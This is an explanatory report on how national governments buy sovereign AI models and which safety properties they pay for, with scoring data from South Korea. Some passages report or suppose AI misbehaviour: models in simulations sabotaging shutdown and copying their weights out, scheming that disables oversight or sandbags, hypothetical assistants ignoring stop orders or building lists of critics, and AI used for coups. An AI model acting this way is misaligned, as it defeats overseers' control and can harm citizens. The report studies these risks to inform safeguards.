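# Sovereign AI purchases by national governments and the safety properties they prioritize

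## What sovereign AI is and which properties a government can ask for

Sovereign AI is a loose term for AI models, data or computing that a state wants under domestic control. The idea spread after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Since then, governments from Taiwan to Switzerland have paid for their own language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and then answer questions or carry out tasks. These governments mostly say they want to keep data in the country, serve the national language and avoid depending on a foreign supplier. A model can meet all of these goals and still help someone build a weapon or help a ministry spy on its critics, so a government that wants protection against either has to ask for it separately.

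A national model is a language model that a government builds, funds or commissions as its country's alternative to foreign ones. The purchasing state is the government that supports the model through a contract, a grant, free computing power or a stake in the company that develops it.

### Definitions of sovereign AI

Sovereign AI has no single accepted definition. *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024), an essay for the law and security site Lawfare, defines it as a government policy under which domestic organizations build, run and control a country's models, computing and data. IBM's broader definition, quoted by Georgetown University's CSET, covers any organization or nation that can control its own AI technology, so a bank could have sovereign AI too. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026) separates "harder" notions, in which every component is domestic,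 from "softer" ones, in which a state keeps some control over its dependencies. The term can be ambiguous even for one component, since people call a data center sovereign because of its location, its owner or the maker of its chips.

The US government alone had taken three positions on AI sovereignty by June 2026, according to *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* in the newsletter consensusdrift. The White House science office told other countries that they could have sovereign AI by adopting American technology. A State Department official called digital sovereignty a trap. The Commerce Department cut foreigners off from two leading models. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observed that governments often invoke sovereignty to justify spending or regulation without explaining how they would achieve it.

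For language models in particular, a more usable definition comes from Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (an LLM is a large language model). The researchers, at Seoul National University, went through academic papers, policy reports, industry memos and interviews, and settled on three conditions:

1. Domestic companies or institutions do most of the development, typically in step with a national AI agenda or with public funding.
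2. The training data comes from local sources, or the developers select it to reflect the country's languages, culture and values.
3. Its backers present the model, openly or by implication, as a national alternative to the dominant English-centered ones.

This definition covers a wide range of models, including Mistral-123B from France, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B from China, a Thai model, and a Nordic model built on Llama 3 from the American company Meta. It sets no conditions on who can switch a model off or what the model must refuse to do. In their own tests, Chae and colleagues found that developers had often missed basic safety standards.

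Some definitions of sovereign AI mention safety. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) lists four things a state should keep operational autonomy over: data, computing, model adaptation and safety controls. Under this definition, the state holds the safety controls and can tighten them or turn them off.

Chavez's survey covers seven governments that had backed national models: Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. Their most common stated aim was to protect and promote the national language. Others were to protect the culture, avoid dependence on foreign technology and help the economy. Protection against dangerous use was not among the main goals he identified. Governments also bought computing power. France, for example, spent about $44 million on new chips for a state-owned supercomputer, which Chavez counts as sovereign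 AI. He also counts TAIDE, Taiwan's $7.4 million language model, even though it is adapted from Llama.

### Four ways to get a national model

A government can train a model from scratch, adapt an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter), have a foreign company customize one of that company's models, or host a foreign model on machines inside the country. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divides the options more finely, along a range in which cost and control rise together. It is a guide for governments written partly by developers of Singapore's and Switzerland's national models.

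| Route | Who can change the model | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|
| Train from scratch | The domestic developer, down to the training data | Nobody, once the model exists; chip and cloud suppliers can hold up the next one |
| Adapt an open-weight model | The domestic developer, from the published weights onward | Nobody, for a copy already downloaded; the original developer can withhold later versions |
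| Have a foreign company customize its model | The company; the buyer adjusts what the company allows | The company, or its home government |
| Host a foreign model on domestic machines | Whoever holds the weights and the right to alter them | Whoever runs the machines; nobody at a distance if they are truly disconnected |

Training from scratch costs the most. Switzerland's Apertus, with 70 billion parameters, took about 6 million chip-hours, and Lu and colleagues report that the arrival of a large public supercomputer prompted the project. Developers who train from scratch decide everything about the model, including which texts it learns from, but they still depend on foreign suppliers for hardware. Singapore trained SEA-LION, its family of models for Southeast Asian languages, on Amazon's cloud. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026)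 reports that US export controls on Nvidia chips caused long delays to Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

Adapting an open-weight model is far cheaper than training one from scratch. The usual method is fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, often after a longer round of training on local text. A 70-billion-parameter version of SEA-LION that started from Llama took about 76,000 chip-hours, roughly an eightieth of the figure for Apertus. (The ratio is rough because published figures often cover only the final run.) A company cannot recall a model that a ministry has already downloaded, but it can attach conditions to the license. The license for Meta's first LLaMA did not permit commercial use, which was one reason Singapore trained its first SEA-LION models from scratch. Developers of open-weight models also rarely disclose everything about the original training, so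 a state may be unable to fully inspect a model even though it has full power to change it.

When a government uses a customized foreign model, the vendor keeps most of the control over it. Meinhardt and colleagues counted 18 initiatives under the OpenAI for Countries program by June 2026, in which partner countries can adapt OpenAI's models to local languages and needs but cannot inspect or modify the underlying systems. Other vendors license a base model and let the government fine-tune it in its own secure environment, which gives the government more control over how the model behaves.

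The risk of a cutoff became real on June 12, 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, another leading American developer, to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to consensusdrift, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer because it could not check nationality in real time. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Washington lifted the controls on June 30. It also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). A ministry in another country that ran its public services on Fable 5 would have lost access for almost three weeks, regardless of its contract.

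A country can host a foreign model domestically in several ways. In the loosest arrangement that Meinhardt and colleagues describe, an American cloud company owns and runs everything and adds software controls over where data goes. In a tighter one, a local firm operates the cloud with the American company's technology. The tightest has no link to the supplier's global network and sometimes none to the internet, which should rule out a remote "kill switch", although the researchers note doubts about how disconnected some of these systems are. Isolated systems also get no automatic updates, and commercial models go out of date within months to about a year. Chinese suppliers sell in this market too, including Zhipu AI, which according to CSET offers foreign governments Chinese models together with hardware for their own premises.

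### Data localization and the CLOUD Act

Data localization rules require organizations to store and process data inside the country. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) lists them among the policies states use to put a general wish for sovereignty into practice. They appeal to governments because an inspector can visit the building where the data is kept. Local or on-premises deployment prevents access under foreign law only if the company running the machines is also beyond the reach of foreign law. Lu and colleagues therefore overstate the protection when they write that such deployment eliminates the risk.

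The US *CLOUD Act* (2018, section 2713) requires providers of communication or remote computing services to preserve, back up or disclose customer data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. An American court can therefore reach data on a server in Paris that an American company runs, regardless of French data localization rules.

Investigators can get the contents of communications only with a warrant from a US court, which requires probable cause to believe that the communications contain evidence of a crime, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act*. Microsoft France's general counsel told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that data from a French public purchasing body would never go to the US government without French consent. He added that such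 a transfer had never happened, according to heise online's *Not sovereign*. The lack of past transfers does not remove a purchasing state's worry about what a foreign court could order.

Technical and corporate fixes help to different degrees. Microsoft lets customers hold their own encryption keys outside its cloud, so that it cannot read the data it stores. This protects an archive better than an AI service, because a model ordinarily has to work on readable text. In France, the defense group Thales holds a majority of S3NS, a cloud that runs on Google's technology and is meant to ensure that no American company has the data to hand over. Amazon instead owns its European cloud through German subsidiaries and staffs it with EU residents, which Meinhardt and colleagues judge to be a narrower legal protection. Its extent is hard to determine because, as *Defining the Scope of 'Possession,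 Custody, or Control' for Privacy Issues* (2019) points out, the Act never defines the phrase that determines its reach.

Governments still disagree on this point. The European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act on June 3, 2026, with four tiers of cloud sovereignty for sensitive government work. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud in Sensitive Government Work* (2026) reported that US providers could not legally meet its standards because of the US CLOUD Act. The News International's *US CLOUD Act sparks global concerns as Rubio directs diplomats to defend it* (2026) reported that US Secretary of State Marco Rubio ordered diplomats on November 23 to counter foreign objections to the CLOUD Act. The London think tank Chatham House also notes long-standing concern over China, which requires companies storing data within its jurisdiction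 to give the state access.

Being forced to disclose data is also a different problem from losing access to a model. The CLOUD Act gives the US government no power to withdraw a model. The Commerce Department used export controls to do that in June, and keeping data in the country does not protect against them.

### Properties beyond data localization

Localization is one of at least six properties that a purchasing state can write into a contract. Even careful authors conflate some of them. Lu and colleagues, for example, describe alignment as making a model's behavior safe, lawful and consistent with national or regional norms, but a model's behavior could easily meet one of those criteria and not the others.

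Cultural fit is how well a model handles a country's languages, facts, customs and norms. Taiwan's national academy encountered a failure of cultural fit in 2023, when users asked a trial model about National Day and it answered October 1, which is China's National Day. Cultural fit can conflict with safeguards. SEA-LION's developers complained of a "West Coast American bias" in US models, and Chavez took this to suggest misgivings about those models' guardrails as well as their data.

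State controllability is the purchasing state's power to run, change, restrict or switch off a model without another party's permission. Ownership does not guarantee this power, because a ministry that owns all its servers may still need the vendor's engineers to change a setting. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty (formal control over ownership, jurisdiction and access) from operational sovereignty (the ability to observe what the system is doing and act on it).

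Misuse safeguards stop people from using a model to do serious harm. Developers train models to refuse some requests, filter what goes in and out, and watch accounts for suspicious patterns. Publishing the weights weakens all of these safeguards, because anyone with a copy can fine-tune away the refusals and run the model without the filters or monitoring. Nearly all the national models in Chavez's survey were open or due to be.

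Alignment means that a model reliably pursues what its developers and operators intend, even when nobody is observing it. People in this field also use the word in senses that don't cover this. *Sovereign AI* (2025) uses "normative alignment" to mean fit with local languages, values and cultural priorities. Fortune (2026) reported that when the Commerce Department released Fable 5, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote of ensuring its "alignment" with US interests.

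Limits on the state are safeguards that also bind the purchasing government, such as a ban on mass surveillance. Chatham House warns that governments can use sovereign AI for repression and surveillance, and Stanford HAI notes that authoritarian governments have already used the language of digital sovereignty to justify censorship. Elected governments can misuse a model too, so their contracts raise the same question of whether anything prevents the buyer from doing so.

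### Three requests to one assistant

Suppose a ministry runs an assistant that answers citizens' questions, searches official records and carries out tasks for staff. It is fluent in the national language, and all its data stays in the country. It gets three requests in one week.

When a citizen asks a model for help making a weapon, misuse safeguards determine how it responds. Localization doesn't affect the answer, and cultural fit may make the answer more dangerous, since a fluent model gives clearer instructions. State controllability helps only if the ministry uses it to add filters, because it also lets the ministry remove them.

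Suppose an official asks the assistant to search private messages and list the people who criticize the government. The official has a valid login and the right clearance, so account monitoring designed to catch outsiders may not flag the request. The property that covers this request is limits on the state. Alignment in the narrow sense does not prevent the search and could enable it, because an assistant that faithfully pursues the ministry's aims will produce the list if the ministry wants it. Controllability has the same problem, because a government that can retrain its model can train it not to refuse. A foreign supplier's terms might forbid the search, but relying on them would leave the state with the dependence it was trying to escape. Otherwise, the limit has to come from an institution the ministry does not control, such as a court or an independent regulator with access to the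 logs.

Then an operator sees the assistant sending the wrong letters to thousands of pensioners and tells it to stop. Alignment determines whether the assistant obeys, and state controllability determines whether the operator can shut it down if it doesn't. A system can have one property without the other. An aligned assistant on a foreign company's servers may stop at once, even though the ministry couldn't have shut it down itself. If the assistant is misaligned but runs on the ministry's own servers, it may ignore the instruction until someone cuts the power, after some of the letters have already gone out.

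Different purchases would give different results. An open-weight model that a contractor has tuned almost entirely for language might explain the weapon, compile the list and stop promptly when told. A customized foreign model might refuse both the citizen and the official and stop when the operator tells it to, but become unavailable the following month because of a foreign government's order. A third assistant could refuse both harmful requests but keep sending letters after being told to stop, because it prioritizes finishing the task.

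The three differ in how easily they can be checked before paying. A buyer can test the weapon request by wording it in many ways and counting how often the model complies. Someone other than the buyer has to test the request for a list of critics, because that test is meant to restrain the buyer. The stop command is the hardest to check, since an assistant that halts during a demonstration may not halt during a long task that nobody is watching.

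## Why a purchasing state would or would not pay for safeguards

A government that orders a national model has a budget and limited bargaining power, and each property it asks for uses up some of both. The simplest guess is that it will use them to get whatever benefits itself. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) gives an economic basis for that guess by distinguishing direct alignment, in which an AI system pursues its operator's goals regardless of the effect on anyone else, from social alignment, in which it also takes account of everyone it affects. The difference between the two lies in externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people without their agreement or any compensation. Operators have their own reasons to want direct alignment, but social alignment "may be an afterthought".

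Korinek and Balwit wrote about operators in general, not national models. Applying their reasoning to a purchasing state is therefore an inference, and so is the resulting ranking.

### The incentive argument

If a state is self-interested, it will pay for a safeguard only when the expected harm the safeguard prevents to that state exceeds the cost. In a hypothetical example, a round of testing and filtering costs $10 million and prevents $50 million of expected harm worldwide, a tenth of it to the purchasing state. The state would spend $10 million to save $5 million, so it would decline, even though the world as a whole would gain a net $40 million. If three tenths of the harm fell on the state, it would save $15 million and would pay for the safeguard.

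A purchasing state has a clear reason to pay for control, because a ministry that can run and change its model without anyone's permission keeps the whole benefit. The American order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June showed how much that control can be worth. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo by Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance on a workshop held that month, reports that the order also drew attention to dangerous capabilities, but that governments abroad worried mainly about Washington's "kill switch".

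States have less reason to pay for misuse safeguards, because much of the harm falls abroad. If one country pays for an open-weight model, someone in a second country can download it and use it to attack a third. States have more reason to prevent locally offensive content. When a national model's output insults a religion or gets a national holiday wrong, it offends the country's own citizens and embarrasses a minister. Autocratic governments have a further motive because, as Chatham House notes, they worry about how the output of foreign models could affect regime stability.

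Limits on what the state can do with the AI mostly benefit citizens, and they take away some of the control that the government set out to buy. A ministry might turn down a ban on surveillance even if the supplier offered it free. Demand should therefore be strongest for control, followed by safeguards against locally offensive content, then against catastrophic misuse, and weakest for limits on the state.

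### How the Pentagon ranks what it buys

The US military has stated its priorities unusually plainly, though it is not a typical case because it buys from American companies and needs no national alternative to foreign models. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself. His two primary criteria for buying models were whether the military can deploy a supplier's newest model within 30 days of public release and how the model scores on objectivity benchmarks. He also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI service contracts, and told the department to use models free of supplier policies that might restrict lawful military uses. On safety, he wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The Decoder, in *The Pentagon's new AI playbook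 treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*, found the same judgment in a later strategy for AI on warships and with Marine Corps units.

This is close to the predicted order. The department wants current models on its own terms, cares about the slant of their answers, and rejects limits set by suppliers. But it will pay for security. Lawfare reports that all relevant procurement contracts will require standards for protecting the department's AI from cyber and physical threats. This also fits the argument, because the department itself benefits from those standards.

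It is less clear whether a state would pay for safeguards against misuse by outsiders. Stassis (2026), in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*, reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, was concerned about people weaponizing models and held the developers responsible for preventing it. A buyer can evidently want strong safeguards against misuse by everyone else but none on its own use. But Michael was assigning the duty to the companies, which costs the Pentagon much less than writing it into a contract and paying for it.

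### Disasters at home

The argument treats a state rather like a firm, and in one respect that is wrong. A company that causes a catastrophe can lose at most what it is worth, after which it goes bankrupt and others carry the remaining cost. A government cannot walk away from its own hospitals and power grid. For any given accident, then, the share s should be larger for a state than for a private developer, and the state has more reason to pay. (This too is an inference.)

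Anton Leicht, a critic of AI safety groups' strategy outside the United States and China, argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that harm from misuse could reach middle powers first, because their governments give AI less attention and criminals will see their rich populations as targets. He doesn't expect this to produce better safeguards on models. The dangerous models come from the United States and China, which middle powers cannot regulate, so a frightened government would fund defenses instead. Defenses also protect against misuse of any model, while a filter on the national model stops only people who use that model.

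Leicht's point is strongest for foreign models. A national model is the only model on which the purchasing state can set conditions without asking the US or Chinese government, and adding a test to a contract costs little compared with building up a country's cyber defenses. But governments have to believe the danger is real before they pay to reduce it. According to the Stanford memo, cyberattacks, biological threats and rogue AI agents have so far been marginal to most debates about sovereignty because many governments see them as remote. The participants thought this could change as powerful models spread and cause harm across borders.

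### Voters, courts and legislatures

A state is also made up of several institutions that want different things. A ministry that buys a surveillance tool loses some use of it when the contract limits surveillance, but voters and an opposition party that might be surveilled lose nothing.

Civil society groups in two large democracies, Brazil and India, have asked their governments for limits on AI. Just Security's *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty*, whose writers also co-wrote a Freedom House report on internet freedom, describes Brazilian organizations pressing for safeguards for fundamental rights in the country's AI rules, alongside a $4 billion national investment plan. Indian academics and organizations have made similar requests. These requests do not show that either government wrote the safeguards into a purchase. Groups have much less freedom to make such requests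 in countries such as Thailand and Vietnam, which also fund national AI.

Some developers regard limits on a model as part of sovereignty. *Thomson* (2026), a report on building sovereign models, argues that publicly accountable principles should govern them, and draws those principles from an open constitution that anyone can debate and modify. Its developers call alignment to that constitution an aspiration rather than a solved problem. A ministry that adopted the method could also rewrite the constitution.

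Courts are a limited check because they usually act after the harm is done. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that American immunity doctrines protect the government and its officials from liability even for some unlawful acts. Until now, the law has also relied on the people who carry out orders. A soldier or tax inspector can refuse an unlawful order and may be prosecuted for obeying it. The threat of prosecution cannot deter an AI agent. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan use the term "AI henchman" for an agent that is loyal to its superiors regardless of the law, such as one that picks political opponents for tax audits and leaves no record of that decision.

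Congress could fund government AI agents only if the agencies first prove, by a specified test, that the agents will refuse illegal orders. A legislature has less reason than those agencies to resist such a condition, because it pays for the AI but does not operate it, and so gives up little by imposing limits. The Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, has asked for such limits in the next annual defense act.

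Congress has so far required the Pentagon to assess AI models but left it to set the standards. The defense act for fiscal year 2026, which Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) examine in *The NDAA*, tells the Pentagon to create a standard framework for assessing the models it uses, but sets no thresholds that a model has to pass. The framework is due in June 2027 and the first assessments of major systems in January 2028, by which time suppliers will have replaced today's models several times. The duty to assess covers systems with at least 500 users a year and excludes those still in research, so a powerful model that only a few dozen officials use could go unassessed.

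A bill proposed by Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would require companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more to report past cases in which their models evaded safeguards or acted without prompting (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). They would also have to tell the department about worrying new conduct within seven days of finding it material. The bill, which has not become law, would give the Pentagon information about misalignment but would not require it to reject a model on that basis.

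### Alignment and control

Alignment does not appear in the ranking, and it is the hardest property to reconcile with the incentive argument. A state does not control a model that ignores its operator or deceives its owner, even if the state owns the servers. A state that cares about control therefore has a selfish reason to pay for alignment. *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment*, from the Center for AI Policy, makes a military version of this case, arguing that no general wants an AI that mixes up North Korea and Italy anywhere near nuclear weapons. However, that example is about accuracy, which buyers would test anyway.

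Pistillo and Stix (2025) make a more careful case in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, starting from two principles the US military had already adopted. A model should be reliable, meaning it dependably does what it is designed to do, and governable, meaning its users can disengage or deactivate it. Scheming undermines both, because a scheming model pursues goals its developers or users did not intend and hides those goals or its abilities. In controlled simulations, researchers have seen models try to sabotage their own shutdown and to copy their parameters to what they took to be an outside server.

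Pistillo and Stix want the department to run two kinds of test. Scheming evaluations check for eight behaviors, including disabling oversight, deliberately scoring badly, secretly gaining access to restricted tools and lying. In case those tests miss something, control evaluations have human testers play a misaligned model and try to get past the monitoring, access restrictions and shutdown powers meant to contain it. Testing would begin in a controlled environment and then move to realistic work, starting with low-stakes tasks and unclassified data. Before testing began, the agency would write down an acceptable failure rate, such as a maximum number of covert acts across several thousand tests, and this rate could be zero for warfighting.

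A purchasing state can enforce the tests through the contract. In mid-2025 the Pentagon ordered prototypes from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI under "other transaction" agreements worth up to $200 million each. Such agreements leave almost everything open to negotiation. A prototype agreement contains success metrics, and a company that meets them can win a follow-on production contract. Pistillo and Stix would include the failure rates among those metrics, so that a developer whose model schemed too often would not get the production contract.

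The proposal has limits, most of which Pistillo and Stix concede. Tests can show that a model is unreliable but cannot prove that it is reliable. Nobody can yet say what rate of scheming is tolerable, and newer models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them. Pistillo and Stix also work at Apollo Research, which runs such tests and would presumably gain customers. Apollo's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) argues that the defense act closely reflects the principles of reliability and governability. The act covers these subjects but does not require a scheming test, and a month after Apollo's post Hegseth told the department to accept imperfect alignment for the sake of speed.

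A state that strongly values control may still buy a model without paying for alignment. One inferred explanation is that control and speed give results a minister can see, while alignment is hard to check before paying. A buyer who cannot tell an aligned model from one that only behaves well in demonstrations has little reason to pay extra for the aligned one.

### Obedience to the state and safety for the public

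Even a state that did pay for alignment might not make the public safer. Pistillo and Stix note that a model can follow its developer's published principles and still conflict with its government user, for instance when those principles protect privacy and the user wants intelligence gathered. They count covert whistleblowing as a failure, so if an official asked an assistant for a list of the government's critics, the assistant would fail if it secretly alerted a journalist and pass if it compiled the list and told nobody.

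The model would also pass if it refused openly, because an open refusal hides nothing. Alignment is therefore partly compatible with limits on the state, since a model could decline an unlawful order, say so, and shut down when told to. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan want similar agents, which are loyal to their superiors but will not break the law for them. Such a model would satisfy a state that only wanted the power to switch it off. But state controllability usually also includes the power to retrain the model, which can remove the refusal.

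Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, distinguish two dangers. Someone could build a secret loyalty to a hidden master into an AI system, or institutional leaders could make an AI workforce openly and exclusively loyal to themselves, so that they no longer depended on officials who might refuse to help seize power. A purchasing state has good reason to look for secret loyalties, since it would be among the first victims, and here its interest matches the public's. It has no such reason to look for open loyalty to its own leaders. Forethought's summary of the report, also titled *AI-enabled coups*, recommends that governments use procurement terms to make developers audit for secret loyalties. It also recommends rules to keep government AI from serving partisan interests, which would have to bind the buyers themselves. *The Alignment Trap*, a forum post, goes furthest,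 arguing that well-aligned AI could strengthen repressive governments by removing the human weaknesses that have always limited them.

### Weaker models and inherited safeguards

A purchasing state has two good answers to the charge that it neglects misuse.

One reason a state might not pay for safeguards is that its model is not dangerous enough to matter. Leicht describes advanced AI as the work of two great powers alone, and Brookings, in *Middle power AI agency*, judges that scattered national projects in the low billions of dollars are unlikely to change the strategic balance. If a better model is already free to download, a would-be attacker gains little from a national one, H in the formula is close to zero, and it is sensible to skip expensive tests for weapons risks. But this reason will not hold indefinitely, since a model that trails the leaders by a year or two will eventually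 have the abilities that worry people about the leaders now. It also doesn't justify skipping limits on the state's own use of the model, because even a mediocre model with access to ministry records can sort citizens' messages by political opinion.

Safeguards also come with the product. A state that adapts someone else's model starts with whatever refusals the original developer trained into it, and a state that buys a service gets the supplier's filters. Foreign partners sometimes insist on more. *Sovereign AI* notes that Microsoft's deal with the Emirati company G42 came with an agreement between the US and Emirati governments and a commitment on AI safety and security. The Stanford memo considers a more general bargain, in which the United States would guarantee access to its best models in exchange for safety commitments. It lists serious obstacles, including doubts about whether Washington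 would keep its word.

A state can save money by building on a model that already has safeguards, although fine-tuning may damage them. If the resulting national model refuses to help with a weapon, that may be because a company in California trained the original model to refuse, so the refusal does not show that the state asked for it. The contract or funding call is better evidence of what the state requested.

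### When state demand adds safety work

Large developers already test their models and train them to refuse dangerous requests, because they have other customers and their own reputations to protect. A government clause that requires the same work adds only paperwork, so state spending makes a difference when it funds work that nobody else would have paid for.

States have the clearest reason to pay for safeguards when they buy custom models for secret use. Pistillo and Stix observe that a model built for classified networks will probably never reach the public, so outside researchers will not find its flaws and independent testers will not see it before release. If the government does not ask for tests, nobody will. By inference, the same may hold for languages that large developers neglect. A purchasing state could be the only customer willing to pay for testing refusals in Khmer, for example.

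The buyer also needs to be able to refuse the deal. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that AI companies were proposing safety measures to keep getting federal contracts. This suggests that the threat of losing sales can lead companies to do safety work. However, the measures were secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies would have taken them anyway. A small country that buys a customized model from the same companies has much less leverage over them, but it has more over a domestic developer that depends on its grants.

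Publishing the results would spread the benefit. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, another forum post, claims that states lose nothing by sharing alignment methods, since these prevent loss of control without giving anyone an edge over rivals. This conflicts with the Center for AI Policy's claim that alignment wins arms races. States will pay for alignment and keep it secret if it makes weapons work better, but if it gives no edge, they can share it freely and have less reason to fund it. Which claim holds probably depends on the method, and a state that pays for tests of a model's honesty may well treat the results as military secrets.

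Korinek and Balwit suggest a cheaper tool, an impact assessment for publicly funded AI, similar to the ones that governments require before building a highway. Voters would learn from it what their government had bought, though it would not directly change the state's incentives.

### Four predictions

If the incentive argument is roughly right, these patterns should appear in purchases by both democracies and autocracies. Public documents provide only a partial test of the first three patterns, because some contracts are secret and buyers may omit safeguards that a general law already requires.

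1. **Control will outweigh safeguards in purchasing rules.** Governments will give more points, or more binding terms, to domestic ownership, performance and language than to misuse safeguards and alignment combined. Programs that reject otherwise strong bids for failing a safety test would count against this.
2. **Rules on offensive or politically sensitive content will be more specific than rules on catastrophic misuse.** Officials will spell out which statements a model must avoid and leave help with weapons or cyberattacks to general language. The prediction fails if governments set detailed tests for dangerous abilities at least as often as they set detailed speech rules.
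3. **Limits on the state will come from outside the purchasing ministry.** Suppliers, legislatures and courts will be their main source, and ministries with other suppliers to turn to will try to remove them. A ministry that bound itself, and gave an independent body the power to enforce the limit, would be a counterexample.
4. **National models will resist misuse less well than comparable commercial models, unless a base model or a law supplies the safeguards.** Comparable here means similar in size and age. If models that states funded from scratch, under no legal duty to test them, refuse dangerous requests as reliably as their commercial peers, then states value safeguards more than the argument allows.

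## Scoring rules in South Korean and European Union purchases

Two sets of published scoring rules help test the first prediction, that governments will favor control over safeguards when they buy. South Korea's science ministry scores the teams that compete to build its national models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, scored companies that bid to run cloud services for EU institutions. Points are better evidence of priorities than speeches because a buyer with 100 points to assign can give more to one property only by giving less to another. Both buyers also set conditions that carry no points but disqualify any bid that fails to meet them.

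### South Korea's project

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT launched its independent AI foundation model project in June 2025. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to many uses. Nam (2026) reported in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* that the ministry wanted a Korean language model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading ones. The plan was to eliminate models in stages until two remained, then bring those two up to global standards over a year starting in 2027, Money Today (2026) reported.

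In August 2025 the ministry picked five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and the startup Upstage. It turned down five others, including one led by the internet company Kakao. The Asia Business Daily listed the selection criteria: technical ability and experience, the quality of the goals, the quality of the strategy and technology, and the expected impact. The list did not include safety. The ministry gave high marks to teams that promised to let other companies use their models commercially under open-source terms. Releasing models this way helps Korean industry but also makes their refusals easier to remove.

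Most of the support comes in kind. At the start the ministry offered 10 billion won of jointly purchased training data, 20 billion won of broadcast video, and 2.8 billion won per team for custom datasets. It provided chips to three of the teams and agreed to pay researchers whom Upstage recruited abroad. By the second half of 2026 it was promising about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. A ministry official put six months' rent at about 40 billion won (roughly $30 million) per team, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*. Developers that rely on the state for chips this expensive can't easily refuse a safety test, so weak bargaining power on the government's side can't explain a low weight for safety.

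### Where safety sits in the points

The ministry has announced the results of two rounds, in January and August 2026. Both used a 100-point scale.

| Component | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| National benchmark, which includes safety | 10 | 15 |
| Global benchmarks | 30 | 25 |
| Expert panel | 35 | 35 |
| Professional users | 25 | 15 |
| Members of the public | none | 10 |

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks. In the first round, 20 of the 30 global points came from 13 well-known benchmarks that every team took, in areas such as mathematics, reasoning and following instructions. The other 10 came from five benchmarks that compared each team's model with a leading foreign model the team aimed to match. Ten outside experts read the teams' technical reports and training logs, and 49 professional users tried websites built on the models.

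The only component that explicitly included safety was the national benchmark from the National Information Society Agency (NIA). According to Digital Today, it covered mathematics, knowledge, the understanding of long texts, reliability and safety, with the last two assessed together with the AI Safety Institute, the Korean government's testing body. These five areas shared 10 points out of 100, and the reported breakdown gives safety no separate weight. If the areas counted equally, safety was worth 2 points.

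Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026) reported that the NIA benchmark rose from 10 to 15 points in the second round and expanded from five areas to seven, adding Korean language and instruction following. If the points were split equally among the areas, safety would be worth about 2.1 points, up from 2 in the first round. The new panel of 185 citizens accounted for 10 points, nearly five times safety's estimated share.

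In the second round, the global benchmarks consisted of a single index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)* (서, 2026) lists the index's nine component tests, which cover office work, banking tasks, coding, science, long documents and factual knowledge. One tests whether models make up facts, but none tests whether a model refuses to help with an attack.

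A weight of about 2 points is also too small to decide much. Suppose one model gets 90% on the safety tests and a rival gets 50%, an alarming gap. If safety is worth 2.1 points, the safer model gains less than one point on its rival. In the second round, the best and worst teams were 5 points apart in the user evaluation alone. The whole NIA benchmark barely separated the teams. The top score was 13.4 and the average of the four was 13.05, so the lowest can't have been below about 12.0. A large difference in safety could fit within that narrow range only if an opposite difference in another area, such as mathematics, offset it.

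The experts may have rewarded safety too. *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026) reports how their 35 points were divided in the second round: 10 for strategy and technology, 10 for results and plans, and 15 for wider impact and contribution. Safety has no heading of its own, but a panelist could credit it under any of the three. The ministry praised LG's model for reliability and risk management, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026), and LG got the highest expert score despite having the lowest score on the Artificial Analysis index. So the ceiling applies to safety as a named, tested item, and safety's total influence could have been somewhat larger. It was probably still modest, since only 2.4 points separated the best and worst teams in the expert evaluation.

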